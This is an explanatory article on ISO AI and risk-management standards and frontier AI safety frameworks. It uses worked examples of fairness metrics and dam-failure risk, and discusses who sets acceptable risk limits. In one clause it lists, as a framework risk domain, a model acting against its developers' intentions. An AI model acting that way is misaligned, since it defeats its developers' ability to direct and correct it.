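# ISO/IEC 42001, ISO risk-management standards and frontier AI risk

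## What are the ISO standards and the frontier safety frameworks?

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for organisations that develop, provide or use artificial intelligence (AI). An organisation that follows it must run an AI management system, which is a set of policies, roles, processes and controls for its AI. ISO 31000 contains advice on managing risk of any kind, and ISO/IEC 23894 applies that advice to AI. All three documents cover how an organisation conducts itself, and none includes a test that an AI model could pass or fail.

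Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models have also published their own policies, called frontier safety frameworks. Each developer identifies a few ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer then describes how capable a model would have to be for the danger to become serious, and commits to extra safeguards or a halt once a model reaches that level.

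The ISO standards and the frontier safety frameworks come from different people with mostly different concerns. Some researchers want to apply both through a single risk-management process, but it is not obvious that this can work.

### Who writes the standards

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies, such as BSI in the United Kingdom and ANSI in the United States. It works with a sister federation, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), on electrical and computing matters, so many standards carry both names. According to ISO's August bulletin (ISO, 2026), a technical committee circulates a draft among its members until they reach consensus. The national bodies then vote on the draft, which needs approval from at least 75% of those voting. They vote again to confirm the final text.

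The committee for AI is SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC that first met in April 2018. In late 2024 its chair was American, and the heads of its five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China, according to its parent committee for information technology (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). SC 42 set up an advisory group on a management-system standard for AI in October 2019 and approved a project plan a year later (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The first edition of that standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published on 18 December 2023, more than four years after the advisory group began (ISO/IEC, 2023).

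*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the existing AI risk standards mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, and were mostly drafted before general-purpose models appeared.

ISO standards are also slow to be revised. ISO 31000 first appeared in 2009, and ISO's *Risk management* (2018) replaced that edition. ISO confirmed the 2018 text in 2023 and now lists it as due for revision. ISO's catalogue entry for the third edition of *Risk management* lists the comment period on the committee draft as closed, and the Serbian standards institute's entry for the same draft, ISS's *Risk management*, dates that stage to 1 March 2026. Slovenia published ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in May 2026, and the title of SIST's *Information technology* (2026) still refers to the 2023 edition.

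### Requirements, guidance and product safety

Organizations can be certified against only one of the documents discussed here, ISO/IEC 42001.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard that sets requirements for how an organisation runs its policies, roles, processes and reviews. Because these are requirements, an outside body can check an organisation against them and certify in writing that its management system complies. A recognised authority can in turn accredit the certifier, which means confirming that it is competent to do the checking. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page, which advertises its certification service, describes BSI as the first certifier accredited for this standard by UKAS, the British accreditation authority.

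ISO 31000 is sixteen pages of guidance, phrased in terms of what "should" be done. ISO says that it cannot be used for certification, though auditors may take guidance from it. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), then the international association for accreditation, had already opposed any accredited certification to the 2009 edition in its 2017 resolution, *Certification to ISO 31000:2009, Risk management*, on the ground that certification would misuse the standard.

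ISO/IEC 23894, which SC 42 wrote, is also guidance. It follows ISO 31000 closely, as shown by its entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894)* (2026). SC 42 kept the clause structure of ISO 31000 and added remarks on AI where it saw a need, so readers need to have both documents open. The annexes to ISO/IEC 23894 list common objectives and sources of risk for AI, and one of them maps the risk process onto the life cycle of an AI system.

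The basic text of the product-safety tradition is ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which is for people who draft other standards, say for ladders or medical devices. They should consider who will use the product, how those people might foreseeably misuse it, and what hazards arise at each stage from installation to disposal. They should then reduce each risk until it is tolerable, first by changing the design, then by adding guards, and only then by relying on instructions. Guards fail and people ignore instructions, so a toy with no small parts is better than one with a warning about them. Guide 51 bases risk on harm to people, property or the environment, whereas in ISO 31000 risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives.

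### The ISO 31000 process in a school kitchen

The core of ISO 31000 is a process for managing risk. Suppose, for example, that a school kitchen cooks lunch for 300 children, six of whom have a nut allergy.

The school begins with scope, context and criteria. It decides to cover cooked lunches but not food from home. It then considers its context, which includes allergen law, parents' expectations and a supplier that often changes its recipes. Finally, it sets risk criteria for judging whether a risk is acceptable. For example, it might accept a duller menu but tolerate only a remote chance that a child with a known allergy eats nuts. ISO wants organisations to set the criteria at the start of the assessment, then keep reviewing them and amend them if necessary. The standard doesn't provide a number, so the school has to choose its own.

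The next step is identification, which means finding and describing the risks. In a kitchen that feeds children with allergies, these might include pesto served on Thursdays, a ladle shared between two dishes, and a relief cook who has never seen the list of allergic children. The kitchen would also include its supplier, because ISO asks organisations to identify risks whose sources are outside their control.

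In the analysis, the school works out how likely each of these is, how bad it would be, and how well the existing controls work. (A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk.) The main control is the list of names on the kitchen wall, and somebody notices that it is two months old. The analysis can be in words or numbers, but ISO warns that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, and that this becomes a problem when the consequences are severe. It advises combining several techniques. That is probably enough for a kitchen, but it seems inadequate for frontier safety frameworks, where nearly all the dangers are both highly uncertain and severe.

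In evaluation, the school compares the analysis with its criteria. With an old list and a relief cook, the chance is clearly more than remote, so the school has to act. In other cases it might do nothing further, keep its present controls, study the risk more closely or rethink its goals.

Then the school chooses a treatment. It could stop serving nuts, which removes the source of the risk. It could print a new list every morning to make a mistake less likely, or keep adrenaline injectors in the kitchen so that a mistake does less harm. It could share the financial risk with an insurer, or knowingly retain whatever risk is left. ISO's options also include taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity, which would be unusual in a product-safety manual.

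To treat a risk, the school tries a measure, checks whether it worked, and decides whether the residual risk (the risk that remains) is acceptable. If it isn't, the school repeats the process. If no available treatment reduces the risk enough, ISO advises recording the risk and keeping it under review. The school could also close the kitchen, which ISO calls avoiding the risk, but no step in the process requires the school to do so.

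Monitoring, record-keeping and consultation with the people affected continue throughout the process. ISO describes the process as iterative in practice, although people usually draw it as a sequence. When the supplier changes the sauce, for example, the kitchen goes back to identifying risks.

### How a frontier safety framework works

In late 2023, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frontier safety frameworks, and the research organisation METR published a primer on the idea. More than a dozen companies followed after signing the Seoul Commitments, voluntary pledges from an international summit in 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) is a useful survey of the frameworks. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the survey is the companies'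 own account of their policies. It is good evidence of how they designed the frameworks, but not of whether they follow them. Developers rewrite these policies quickly, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all reached a second generation by June 2025, the date of the survey. The company rules described below come from the survey.

A framework covers far fewer risks than a company's ordinary risk policy. Under the Forum's test, a risk belongs in a framework if the model adds danger beyond what existing tools offer, the harm would be severe and large-scale, there is a credible path to it, and it could come suddenly or be impossible to undo. There is no agreed figure for "severe", though the Forum mentions economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. The three risk domains that come up repeatedly are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and autonomous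 behaviour, such as a model acting against its developers' intentions or automating AI research. Every Forum member covered at least two of these.

In Meta's framework, for example, the company starts from a threat scenario in which someone uses a model to help develop a biological weapon. It then asks what the model would have to be able to do for the scenario to come true, and one of its answers is "PhD level proficiency in biology". That is a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers further steps once a model reaches it. Evaluations test whether a model has reached the threshold.

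When a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to assess the risk more closely and perhaps strengthen its protections, even if the model has not hurt anyone and may never do so. Meta considers whether it plans to keep the model on its own servers, give it to a limited group, or publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. It then rates the risk of that kind of release as moderate, high or critical. Other developers focus more on safeguards. Amazon, for example, assesses whether its safeguards stop malicious users from reliably getting the dangerous capability out of the model. If the protection falls short, the developer is supposed to hold back the release, or in some cases stop developing the model.

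The frameworks therefore have two thresholds, a capability threshold for what the model can do and a later one for whether the risk is acceptable with the safeguards in place. The wording of the second is vague. OpenAI's test was whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon's was whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. The Forum quotes no company that puts a probability on the risk. A strict risk threshold would state how likely a harm of a given severity is allowed to be, and the Forum concedes that risk estimates for frontier AI are still more qualitative than those in fields such as nuclear engineering.

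Developers also have to decide what to compare a model with. Anthropic used a fixed baseline, the world of 2023, for its first assessment of a model's risk. Meta measured marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline, by looking for outcomes that existing tools, including other companies' models, did not already make possible. The Forum acknowledges that this approach can lead to "risk creep", in which each new model adds a little to what the last one made possible and the total keeps growing, though no single step crosses a threshold. A fixed baseline avoids this but can leave a careful company at a disadvantage against careless ones. Several developers therefore allowed for exceptions. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they could relax their required safeguards under certain conditions if a competitor went ahead without comparable ones, but promised to stay more cautious than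 that competitor.

### Good qualities and dangerous abilities

ISO/IEC 42001 focuses instead on trustworthiness properties, qualities that people want an AI system to have. When ISO describes the standard's purpose, it repeatedly mentions fairness, transparency, accountability and security. SC 42 has run separate projects on several trustworthiness properties, including the robustness of neural networks, unwanted bias and transparency.

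A bank might use AI to decide on loans. The system is fair, roughly, if it does not turn people down because of their ethnicity. It is robust if a misspelt street name does not change the decision, and transparent if a rejected applicant can find out why. Fairness, robustness and transparency all come in degrees. The bank would generally like more of each, but it may have to accept less of one to get more of another.

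A model could treat all its users alike, explain itself clearly, protect their data and give reliable answers, and still have a dangerous capability, such as being able to walk a novice through producing a pathogen. Its reliability would make that capability more dangerous. The developer cannot simply remove the capability, because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, the biological skills that help to discover drugs are close to those that help to make weapons.

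The ISO standards are mainly about whether an AI system has good qualities, and the frontier safety frameworks are about whether it has dangerous abilities. Ziosi and colleagues want to bring frontier safety practice into line with established risk management, and they sort the unsolved problems of frontier AI by the stages of the ISO risk-management process. They acknowledge that the fit is not good and warn that some of the new practices may undermine the older ones. An organisation could try to combine the two by listing the danger that a model helps someone make a pathogen alongside the danger that it discriminates against loan applicants, and by including a capability threshold among its risk criteria. It is unclear whether the threshold would still stop the organisation from developing or deploying a model.

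## How does ISO/IEC 42001 deal with trustworthiness properties?

The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 lists fairness among the concerns that an organisation needs processes for, but no clause states how fair an AI system has to be. The organisation decides whether fairness is one of its objectives, how to measure it and how much unfairness to accept. The standard requires the organisation to make these decisions through a set process, get managers to approve the result and keep records. The same applies to robustness, privacy and the other trustworthiness properties.

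Suppose a supermarket chain gets more applications for shop jobs than its managers can read. It builds a tool that scores each application, and managers interview only the people with high scores. The chain wants the tool to be fair to women and men, and it wants to conform to ISO/IEC 42001. The standard's wording is the same in many countries. For example, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the international text without deviations.

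### Context, leadership and objectives

Clause 4 requires the chain to work out what its AI systems are for, what role it plays in relation to each one, and which issues inside and outside the company affect how well it can manage them. Its role can determine which requirements and controls apply. Here the chain both develops and uses the tool, and the applicants are what SC 42 calls "AI subjects". The chain must then find out who has a stake in the tool, such as applicants, trade unions and regulators, and what they require. It decides which of those requirements to address through its AI management system. For example, if a union wanted a person to read every application, the chain could note the demand and leave it out of the system.

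The chain also determines what the management system covers. If the system includes stock forecasting but excludes recruitment, the rest of the standard does not apply to the hiring tool. In SIST's text, climate change is the only issue that clause 4 names and requires every organisation to consider. The clauses on context, leadership and risk contain no equivalent requirement for fairness.

Clause 5 requires top management to provide resources, make somebody responsible for keeping the AI management system in line with the standard, and adopt an AI policy. The policy must include a commitment to meet "applicable requirements", which for a hiring tool would include discrimination law. The law can therefore bring fairness into the management system even if nobody at the chain cares about it. It might also supply a test or a figure for fairness, which the standard never does.

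Clause 6.2 covers the chain's objectives for its AI, which must be consistent with the policy and, where practicable, measurable. This clause comes after the clauses on risk, but SC 42 points out that the clauses aren't listed in the order the work is done. The chain needs its objectives early because it has to identify risks in relation to them.

Annex C suggests eleven objectives. According to the contents list of Standards Australia's 2024 edition, they are fairness, privacy, robustness, safety, security, transparency and explainability, accountability, maintainability, environmental impact, AI expertise, and the availability and quality of training and test data. Some of these are not qualities of an AI system; AI expertise, for example, is something the staff have. Annex C is also "informative", which in ISO's vocabulary means it contains no requirements, so the chain can adopt fairness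 and ignore environmental impact, or write its own objective.

The annex's second list gives seven sources of risk: machine learning, the level of automation, a complex environment, a lack of transparency and explainability, hardware, the system's life cycle, and technology that isn't ready. Transparency is an objective on the first list, and a lack of it is a source of risk on the second. Unfairness is not on the second list, but several of the sources could cause it. The hiring tool might be unfair because it learned from biased decisions, or because managers trust its scores and stop reading the applications.

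The annexes to ISO/IEC 23894 contain the same two lists, as the contents of Standards Australia's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) show. An organisation that reads both documents will learn what concerns other people have, but it won't find a threshold that it must meet.

If the chain adopts fairness and writes down the objective that women and men should have a similar chance of getting an interview, it still has to decide what counts as similar.

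### From the objective to a number

Clause 6.1.1 requires an organisation to set its risk criteria. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a table that matches its voluntary framework for AI risk with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The table places the task of determining an organisation's risk tolerance under Clause 6.1.1.

The risk assessment under clause 6.1.2 has the same steps as the school kitchen's. When the chain analyses the risks, it has to consider the consequences of each one for the chain, for individuals and for societies. It also has to consider how likely each risk is, but only "where applicable". The chain chooses the scales for rating consequences and likelihood.

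The chain's list of risks might include the tool giving women lower scores because it learned from ten years of decisions by managers who preferred men for night shifts. To check whether this is happening, the chain needs a measure of fairness. It runs the tool on 1,000 old applications, and the tool picks 150 of the 600 men (25%) and 80 of the 400 women (20%) for interviews. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8, so by this measure the tool disadvantages women.

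The chain could instead look only at applicants who would be good at the job. Suppose experienced recruiters read all 1,000 applications and judge 200 of the men and 90 of the women to be suitable. The tool picked 130 of the suitable men (65%) and 72 of the suitable women (80%). By this measure, the same results put men at a disadvantage.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not determine which measure is right. The chain chooses the first because it is closer to the objective, and sets a minimum ratio of 0.85, which the tool fails to meet. If the chain had set the minimum at 0.8, the tool would have passed and the chain would still have conformed to the standard.

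The standard still limits the chain's choices. Its process must be able to give "consistent, valid and comparable results" each time it assesses the risks, so the chain would struggle to defend switching to a more flattering measure the next year. The process must also be in line with the AI policy, and an auditor could reasonably ask how a minimum of 0.5 fits with a promise of fair hiring. But these checks compare the chain's assessment only with its own policy and earlier assessments. If a rival chose a different measure and minimum, nobody could tell which company's tool was fairer just from knowing that both companies conform.

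SC 42 could hardly have set a single number in the standard, which is meant for any organisation that provides or uses AI. A measure of fairness to job applicants, for example, would not apply to a weather model. Even among hiring tools, the right measure depends on the job and the law. It seems reasonable to let each firm choose a value for a property like fairness to suit local conditions, provided that someone outside the firm can see the value.

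### Controls and the Statement of Applicability

Since the tool failed, the chain has to treat the risk. Under clause 6.1.3, it selects a treatment and determines which controls it needs. It then compares these with the controls in Annex A to check that it hasn't missed a necessary one, and adds its own controls for any needs Annex A doesn't cover. The annex is a checklist for firms that have already considered their risks, so a firm that starts with it reverses the intended order.

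Annex A has 38 controls under nine headings:

| Heading | Controls | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | The AI policy, how it fits with other policies, and its review |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Roles, and a way for people to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Records of resources, including data, tools, computing and staff |
| Impact assessment | 4 | The process, its records, and effects on people and on society |
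| Life cycle | 9 | Aims and processes for development, then each stage from specification to monitoring and logs |
| Data | 5 | How the firm obtains, checks, traces and prepares data |
| Information for others | 4 | User documentation, outside reporting and incidents |
| Use | 3 | Aims and processes for responsible use, and keeping to the intended use |
| Third parties | 3 | Suppliers, customers and who is responsible for what |

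No control has fairness, robustness or privacy in its title. Most controls are activities, such as recording where data came from, and the chain has to work out which of them would make its tool fairer.

The life-cycle controls come closest to testing the system itself. NIST's table pairs the verification and validation control with documenting the test sets, metrics and tools, and with showing that the system is valid and reliable. It pairs the deployment control with showing validity and reliability too, and with recording how far the results hold outside the conditions in which the developer built the system. It pairs the operation and monitoring control with monitoring the system's behaviour in use and eventually retiring it safely. NIST also lists verification among the places where an organisation would decide whether to proceed with developing or releasing a system.

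For the chain, this means checking the ratio before release and perhaps every month afterwards. The chain decides how many applications to test, what result permits release and what monthly figure should raise the alarm. The University of Edinburgh's *Implementation of 42001*, a lecture on the standard, points out that the life-cycle controls place requirements on the process but leave many details undefined. Annex B has guidance on every control, but the lecture notes that most of it is about what an organisation "should" do, and clause 6.1.3 only requires the chain to consider it. For more detail on the engineering, Standards Australia's *New AI Management System standard discussed in recent live event* directs technical staff to ISO/IEC 5338, which covers AI system life-cycle processes.

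The chain records its choices in a Statement of Applicability, which lists all the controls it considers necessary, whether or not they come from Annex A, and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. Under SC 42's definition, the statement must also reflect every risk the chain has identified. A firm can justify leaving out a control on the ground that its risk assessment shows no need for it, or that no outside rule requires it.

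In its statement, the chain might include the control on data provenance, because the trouble began with old hiring decisions. It might leave out the control on customers, because it doesn't sell the tool. It might also add a control that isn't in Annex A, requiring a recruiter to read fifty rejected applications every week.

Suppose the chain also removes career gaps from the tool's input, and the ratio rises to 0.88. That is above the minimum, but women still do slightly worse than men, and this difference is part of the residual risk. The chain's designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk. Only the chain's own criteria and the law limit how much risk they can accept.

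### What impact assessment adds

A risk assessment that starts from the chain's objectives could easily miss a harm that nobody at the chain has thought about. Clause 6.1.4 requires a separate AI system impact assessment. The chain must determine how the tool's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, given the technical and social setting and the applicable laws. It must document the results and consider them in its risk assessment, so a harm found this way can be added to its list of risks.

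The chain might notice that the hiring tool gives low scores to people who write in their second language. In a town where the chain is the largest employer, someone the tool rejects for one shop may have little chance of work at the others. A manager might also misuse the scores a year later to choose whom to dismiss. These problems have little to do with the original objective about women and men.

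NIST's table places the evaluation of fairness and bias under two of the impact-assessment controls, one on individuals and groups and one on society. It places validity and reliability under testing, deployment and documentation. On NIST's reading, then, a firm looks for unfairness mainly by asking whom the system affects. The chain needs both impact assessment and testing. It can't calculate its ratio without a test, but the test won't reveal that it left out second-language applicants.

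Clause 6.1.4 requires the chain to assess the tool's potential harms and take account of the results. It doesn't require the chain to publish them, though the chain "can" make them available to others where appropriate, so the applicants may never see them. The clause also doesn't set a level of harm at which the chain would have to stop using the tool.

SC 42 gives more advice on impact assessments in ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025). Its first main part covers how to set up the process: when to carry out an assessment, how much to include, who is responsible, and who approves the result. The standard recommends assessments throughout a system's life, from design to monitoring after release, with updates as needed.

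Another step is to set thresholds for "sensitive" and "restricted" uses, and scales for rating impacts. The chain might decide that any tool that affects someone's livelihood is sensitive and needs a director's approval. These thresholds apply to how people use a system, unlike the capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks.

The second main part covers what to document. The chain would describe the tool, its purpose, its intended and unintended uses, and the data and models behind it. It would also record where and in which languages it uses the tool, and could consider the second-language applicants at this point. Then it would identify the people affected and describe the benefits and harms, how the tool could fail or people could misuse it, and what the chain plans to do about them. The annexes include a taxonomy of harms and benefits and a sample template.

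Impact assessments and risk assessments are easy to confuse. *Why consider AI system impact assessments*, by the technology trade association techUK, explains that an impact assessment identifies foreseeable effects, while a risk assessment is more about deciding how to reduce them. techUK also admits that impact assessments are hard to tie to a commercial need, and that companies keen to make a profit often misunderstand and fear subjects such as human rights. This is a weakness in a process that a company runs on itself. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42005 says the aim is to assure affected people that the organisation has "appropriately considered" the impacts, but a company can consider an impact carefully and still go ahead with the system.

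### Carrying out the plan and checking it

Clauses 8.2 to 8.4 have the same titles as clauses 6.1.2 to 6.1.4. The chain designs its risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment under clause 6 and carries them out under clause 8. NIST connects clauses 8.2 and 8.4 with regularly looking for new and unexpected risks. For instance, if the chain started using the tool for office jobs, its results from shop jobs might not apply, and it would have to look for risks again.

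Clause 9 covers monitoring, internal audit and management review. SC 42 defines an audit as a systematic and independent way of gathering evidence and judging how far an organisation fulfils the audit criteria. An organisation can carry out its internal audit itself or hire somebody else to do it. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* notes that these requirements make an organisation easier to audit, but that the standard does not include arrangements for outside certification.

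An internal auditor could trace fairness through the chain's records. She would ask for the AI policy, the objective, the risk entry, the reasons for the minimum of 0.85, the test report showing 0.88, the Statement of Applicability, the managers' signed acceptance of the residual risk and the monthly figures. If the figures for July and August were missing, that would be a nonconformity, SC 42's word for failing to fulfil a requirement, because the chain's own plan requires them.

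Clause 10 covers corrective action, which by definition must remove the cause of a problem and stop it from happening again. Here, the checks were missed because only one analyst knew how to run them, and he was on holiday. Running the missing checks in September would fill the gap in the records, but the chain also needs to train a second analyst. Top management would consider such findings in its review and could also decide then that 0.85 was too low.

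NIST's table has a row for risks that are hard to assess with available measurement techniques, and the matching parts of ISO/IEC 42001 are event logs, monitoring and continual improvement. These suit a hiring tool fairly well, but they would be a poor way to deal with a harm too serious to allow even once. The chain processes thousands of applications, so a bias missed in testing will probably show up in the monthly figures, and the chain can then correct the tool and invite some of the rejected applicants to an interview.

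## Whose risk do these standards manage, and who decides how much is acceptable?

A supermarket chain with an unfair hiring tool can repair most of the damage, and it has selfish reasons to do so, since a discrimination case would lose it money and customers. Its interests therefore overlap with the applicants'. The overlap is much smaller when an organisation could cause a disaster that would harm other people far more than it could ever harm the organisation. Whether the ISO process can deal with such a disaster depends on what counts as risk and on who decides how much is acceptable.

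### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, whether good, bad or both. A bakery that opens a second shop might lose its savings or double its profits, and both possibilities are part of the risk. The definition suits a document about creating and protecting value. ISO 31000 covers the risk that organisations face, as does ISO's separate vocabulary of risk terms.

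ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether people could avoid or limit the harm. The definition excludes gains and doesn't depend on anyone's objectives. If a bakery's oven explodes, the burns count as harm whether or not the bakery had an objective about burns.

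Suppose a company worth £50 million owns a dam above a town. If the dam burst, the flood would kill about 1,000 people and do £2 billion of damage. Engineers put the chance of this at 1 in 1,000 a year. A new spillway would cost £500,000 a year and reduce the chance to 1 in 10,000.

The company can't lose more than the £50 million it owns. Its expected loss is therefore £50,000 a year without the spillway and £5,000 with it, so it would pay £500,000 to save £45,000. For the town, the spillway would reduce the expected damage from £2 million a year to £200,000, and the expected deaths from one a year to one every ten years. The spillway is a bad investment for the company even though it is a very good one for everybody together, and both calculations use the same probabilities. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court can't make a company pay damages with money it doesn't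 have.

The directors might build the spillway anyway, presumably because they don't want a thousand people to drown. ISO 31000 allows them to make the town's safety one of the company's objectives. A flood would then be a very bad effect on that objective, and the two definitions would give much the same answer. But under ISO 31000 the deaths count for their own sake only if the company chooses that objective, while under Guide 51 they count whatever the company's objectives are.

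A frontier AI developer is worth far more than the dam company, but it still could not pay for the damage from a pandemic that its model had helped someone start.

### How much a company can bear

Ziosi and colleagues describe two established ways to set criteria for accepting risk. Both appear in IEC 31010, a companion standard on risk assessment techniques, but they give very different answers for the dam.

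Risk-bearing capacity is how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. IMA (2019), a professional body for management accountants, describes it as a company's overall ability to absorb potential losses. The board then approves the types and total amount of risk the company is willing to take to pursue its business objectives.

Suppose the dam company could lose £10 million and keep trading. Knowing this helps it decide how much to gamble on the price of electricity. It helps much less with floods, because once a loss is big enough to ruin the company, a bigger one makes no difference to it. A scale based on risk-bearing capacity would give the top mark both to a flood that destroyed £60 million of empty warehouses and to one that killed 1,000 people, because either would finish the company.

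The company has a reason to avoid ruin, and this gives the town some protection. But many firms run a risk of bankruptcy higher than 1 in 1,000 a year for ordinary reasons, and their owners accept it.

The other method, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), divides safety risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are intolerable, and those in the bottom band are low enough to accept without further treatment. In the middle band, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit.

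The spillway passes this test easily, as it would prevent £1.8 million of damage a year and nine deaths a decade for £500,000 a year. Suppose a second spillway would cost £3 million a year and reduce the chance of a flood from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. It would prevent £100,000 of damage a year and one death every twenty years. The company could reasonably argue that the cost was out of proportion to the benefit.

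ALARP is much better than risk-bearing capacity for the people below the dam, because it counts harm to them even when the company could never pay for it. Someone still has to decide what is reasonable, and if the company did, it could declare the first spillway disproportionate too.

These calculations also depend on the engineers' figure of 1 in 1,000. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to very uncertain dangers and to harms that are hard to quantify. There is no record of past frontier AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate.

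### Retaining a risk that other people bear

The school kitchen's choices fall into four basic treatments: modify, retain, avoid or share the risk. e-Governance Academy's *Risk Treatment and Security Controls* takes these from an information-security standard. The dam company could modify its risk by building the spillway, retain it by doing nothing more, avoid it by draining the reservoir, or share it by buying insurance. Only building the spillway or draining the reservoir would make a flood less likely.

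Retaining the risk is sensible for many business losses. Fraunhofer's *Risk Treatment*, a collection of official definitions, gives the example of accepting a risk because preventing it would cost more than the damage. A sweet shop that loses £300 a year to shoplifters shouldn't pay £20,000 for a guard. The shop would pay for either the theft or the guard, so it can compare the two and choose the cheaper. The dam company would be applying the same reasoning if it didn't build the spillway, but other people would suffer most of the damage.

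Sharing risk works well when money can repair the loss. If the sweet shop burns down, its insurer pays for a new one. Insuring the dam would also help the town somewhat, because the survivors might receive more than the company owns, and an insurer might insist on inspecting the dam before covering it. But insurance wouldn't bring anyone back, and the policy alone wouldn't make the dam stronger. Ziosi and colleagues exclude both risk transfer and risk acceptance from their definition of risk mitigation because neither reduces harm.

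Retaining some risk of mass death can be unavoidable. In Guide 51, ISO/IEC accept that every product leaves some residual risk, and even a dam with ten spillways could burst. Somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Letting the company decide is a problem because the people in the town would drown if the dam burst.

### Who sets the limit in aviation and nuclear power

Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Under the guide, that level can also depend on the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, on what the product has to do, and on cost. The guide doesn't specify who should find out what society's values are.

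In aviation and nuclear power, government agencies decide how much risk is acceptable. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares AI with four older industries and finds that agencies commonly set this level and companies have to prove that they meet it. The figures below for American and French reactors come from that paper, and those for American aircraft and British nuclear plants come from Ziosi and colleagues.

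| Industry | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| US nuclear power | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 a year per reactor |
| US nuclear power | A large release of radioactivity | 1 in a million a year per reactor |
| French nuclear power | Reactor failure | 1 in 100,000 a year per reactor |
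| UK nuclear power | Death | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year per plant, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |

The aviation figure comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It covers only failures of the aircraft, so crashes from all causes can be more frequent than one in a billion hours. The dam figure of 1 in 1,000 a year is ten times the American limit for damage to a reactor core, which can happen without killing anyone.

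Behrens and Özcan say that numbers matter less in Britain, where the Office for Nuclear Regulation relies on ALARP. The British figures in the table are compatible with this because they mark only the edges of the bands. For risks between those edges, the operator submits a safety case, a document in which it sets out the hazards and argues that it has reduced the risks as far as is practicable. The regulator judges each case individually.

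A nuclear operator that fails to satisfy its regulator can lose its licence, and an aircraft manufacturer needs official approval before its planes can carry passengers. The numerical limits on risk work largely because authorities can enforce them in these ways.

Governments were often slow to introduce such rules. According to Behrens and Özcan, the United States first adopted safety guidelines for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures, including that of the Teton Dam in 1976.

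Under ISO 31000, the organisation sets its own limit. Top management establishes "the amount and type of risk that may or may not be taken", and the risk criteria follow from that. ISO also expects oversight bodies, such as a board, to make sure the risks are appropriate in the context of the organisation's objectives. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation also sets the limit, as the supermarket did with its minimum ratio.

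The ISO process works well with a risk limit set outside the company. ISO expects organisations to recognise their legal obligations, so an aircraft manufacturer could enter the FAA's figure as a risk criterion and build its whole process around it. If no regulator has set a limit, the company has to set one itself. Behrens and Özcan found that this was largely the case in AI, where risk management relied mainly on companies governing themselves.

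### What happened to Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company didn't have adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

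There is a serious argument for the change. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the public may face the same danger from less careful companies, and the careful developer loses its influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic had also allowed for such exceptions before, and it made the change in a published policy.

The size of a company's lead over its rivals doesn't make its own model any less able to help someone build a weapon. Perhaps the extra danger from that model is small if a rival's model can do the same things, but people outside the company, who had no vote on that question, might want to settle it for themselves. An aircraft manufacturer can't relax the one-in-a-billion limit on its own when a rival is about to launch a new plane. It would have to persuade the FAA.

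Regulators change their limits too, and sometimes they do so because an industry has lobbied them. They at least don't sell the product.

Nothing in ISO 31000 would have hindered Anthropic's decision. A company could replace a strict criterion with a looser one and still fully follow the standard's advice on reviewing criteria. Guide 51 also calls for reviews of the tolerable level of risk, but mainly when new technology or knowledge makes a safer product affordable, which would be a reason to make the limit stricter.

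### Critics and defenders of ISO 31000

Some risk specialists think ISO 31000 is a poor guide even for the organisations that use it. In *ISO 31000:2009—The New International Standard on Risk Management*, Matthew Leitch (2010) complained that the first edition was unclear, that nobody could comply with it, and that it would lead to illogical decisions. He also objected that it contained little about probability, data and models.

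The second edition doesn't really answer the complaint about probability. ISO still allows an organisation to determine likelihood "objectively or subjectively, qualitatively or quantitatively", and one of the main changes it lists is a shorter text meant to fit many needs and contexts. The dam company could call a flood "unlikely" and never write down 1 in 1,000. Without that number, nobody in the town could calculate that the spillway is worth building.

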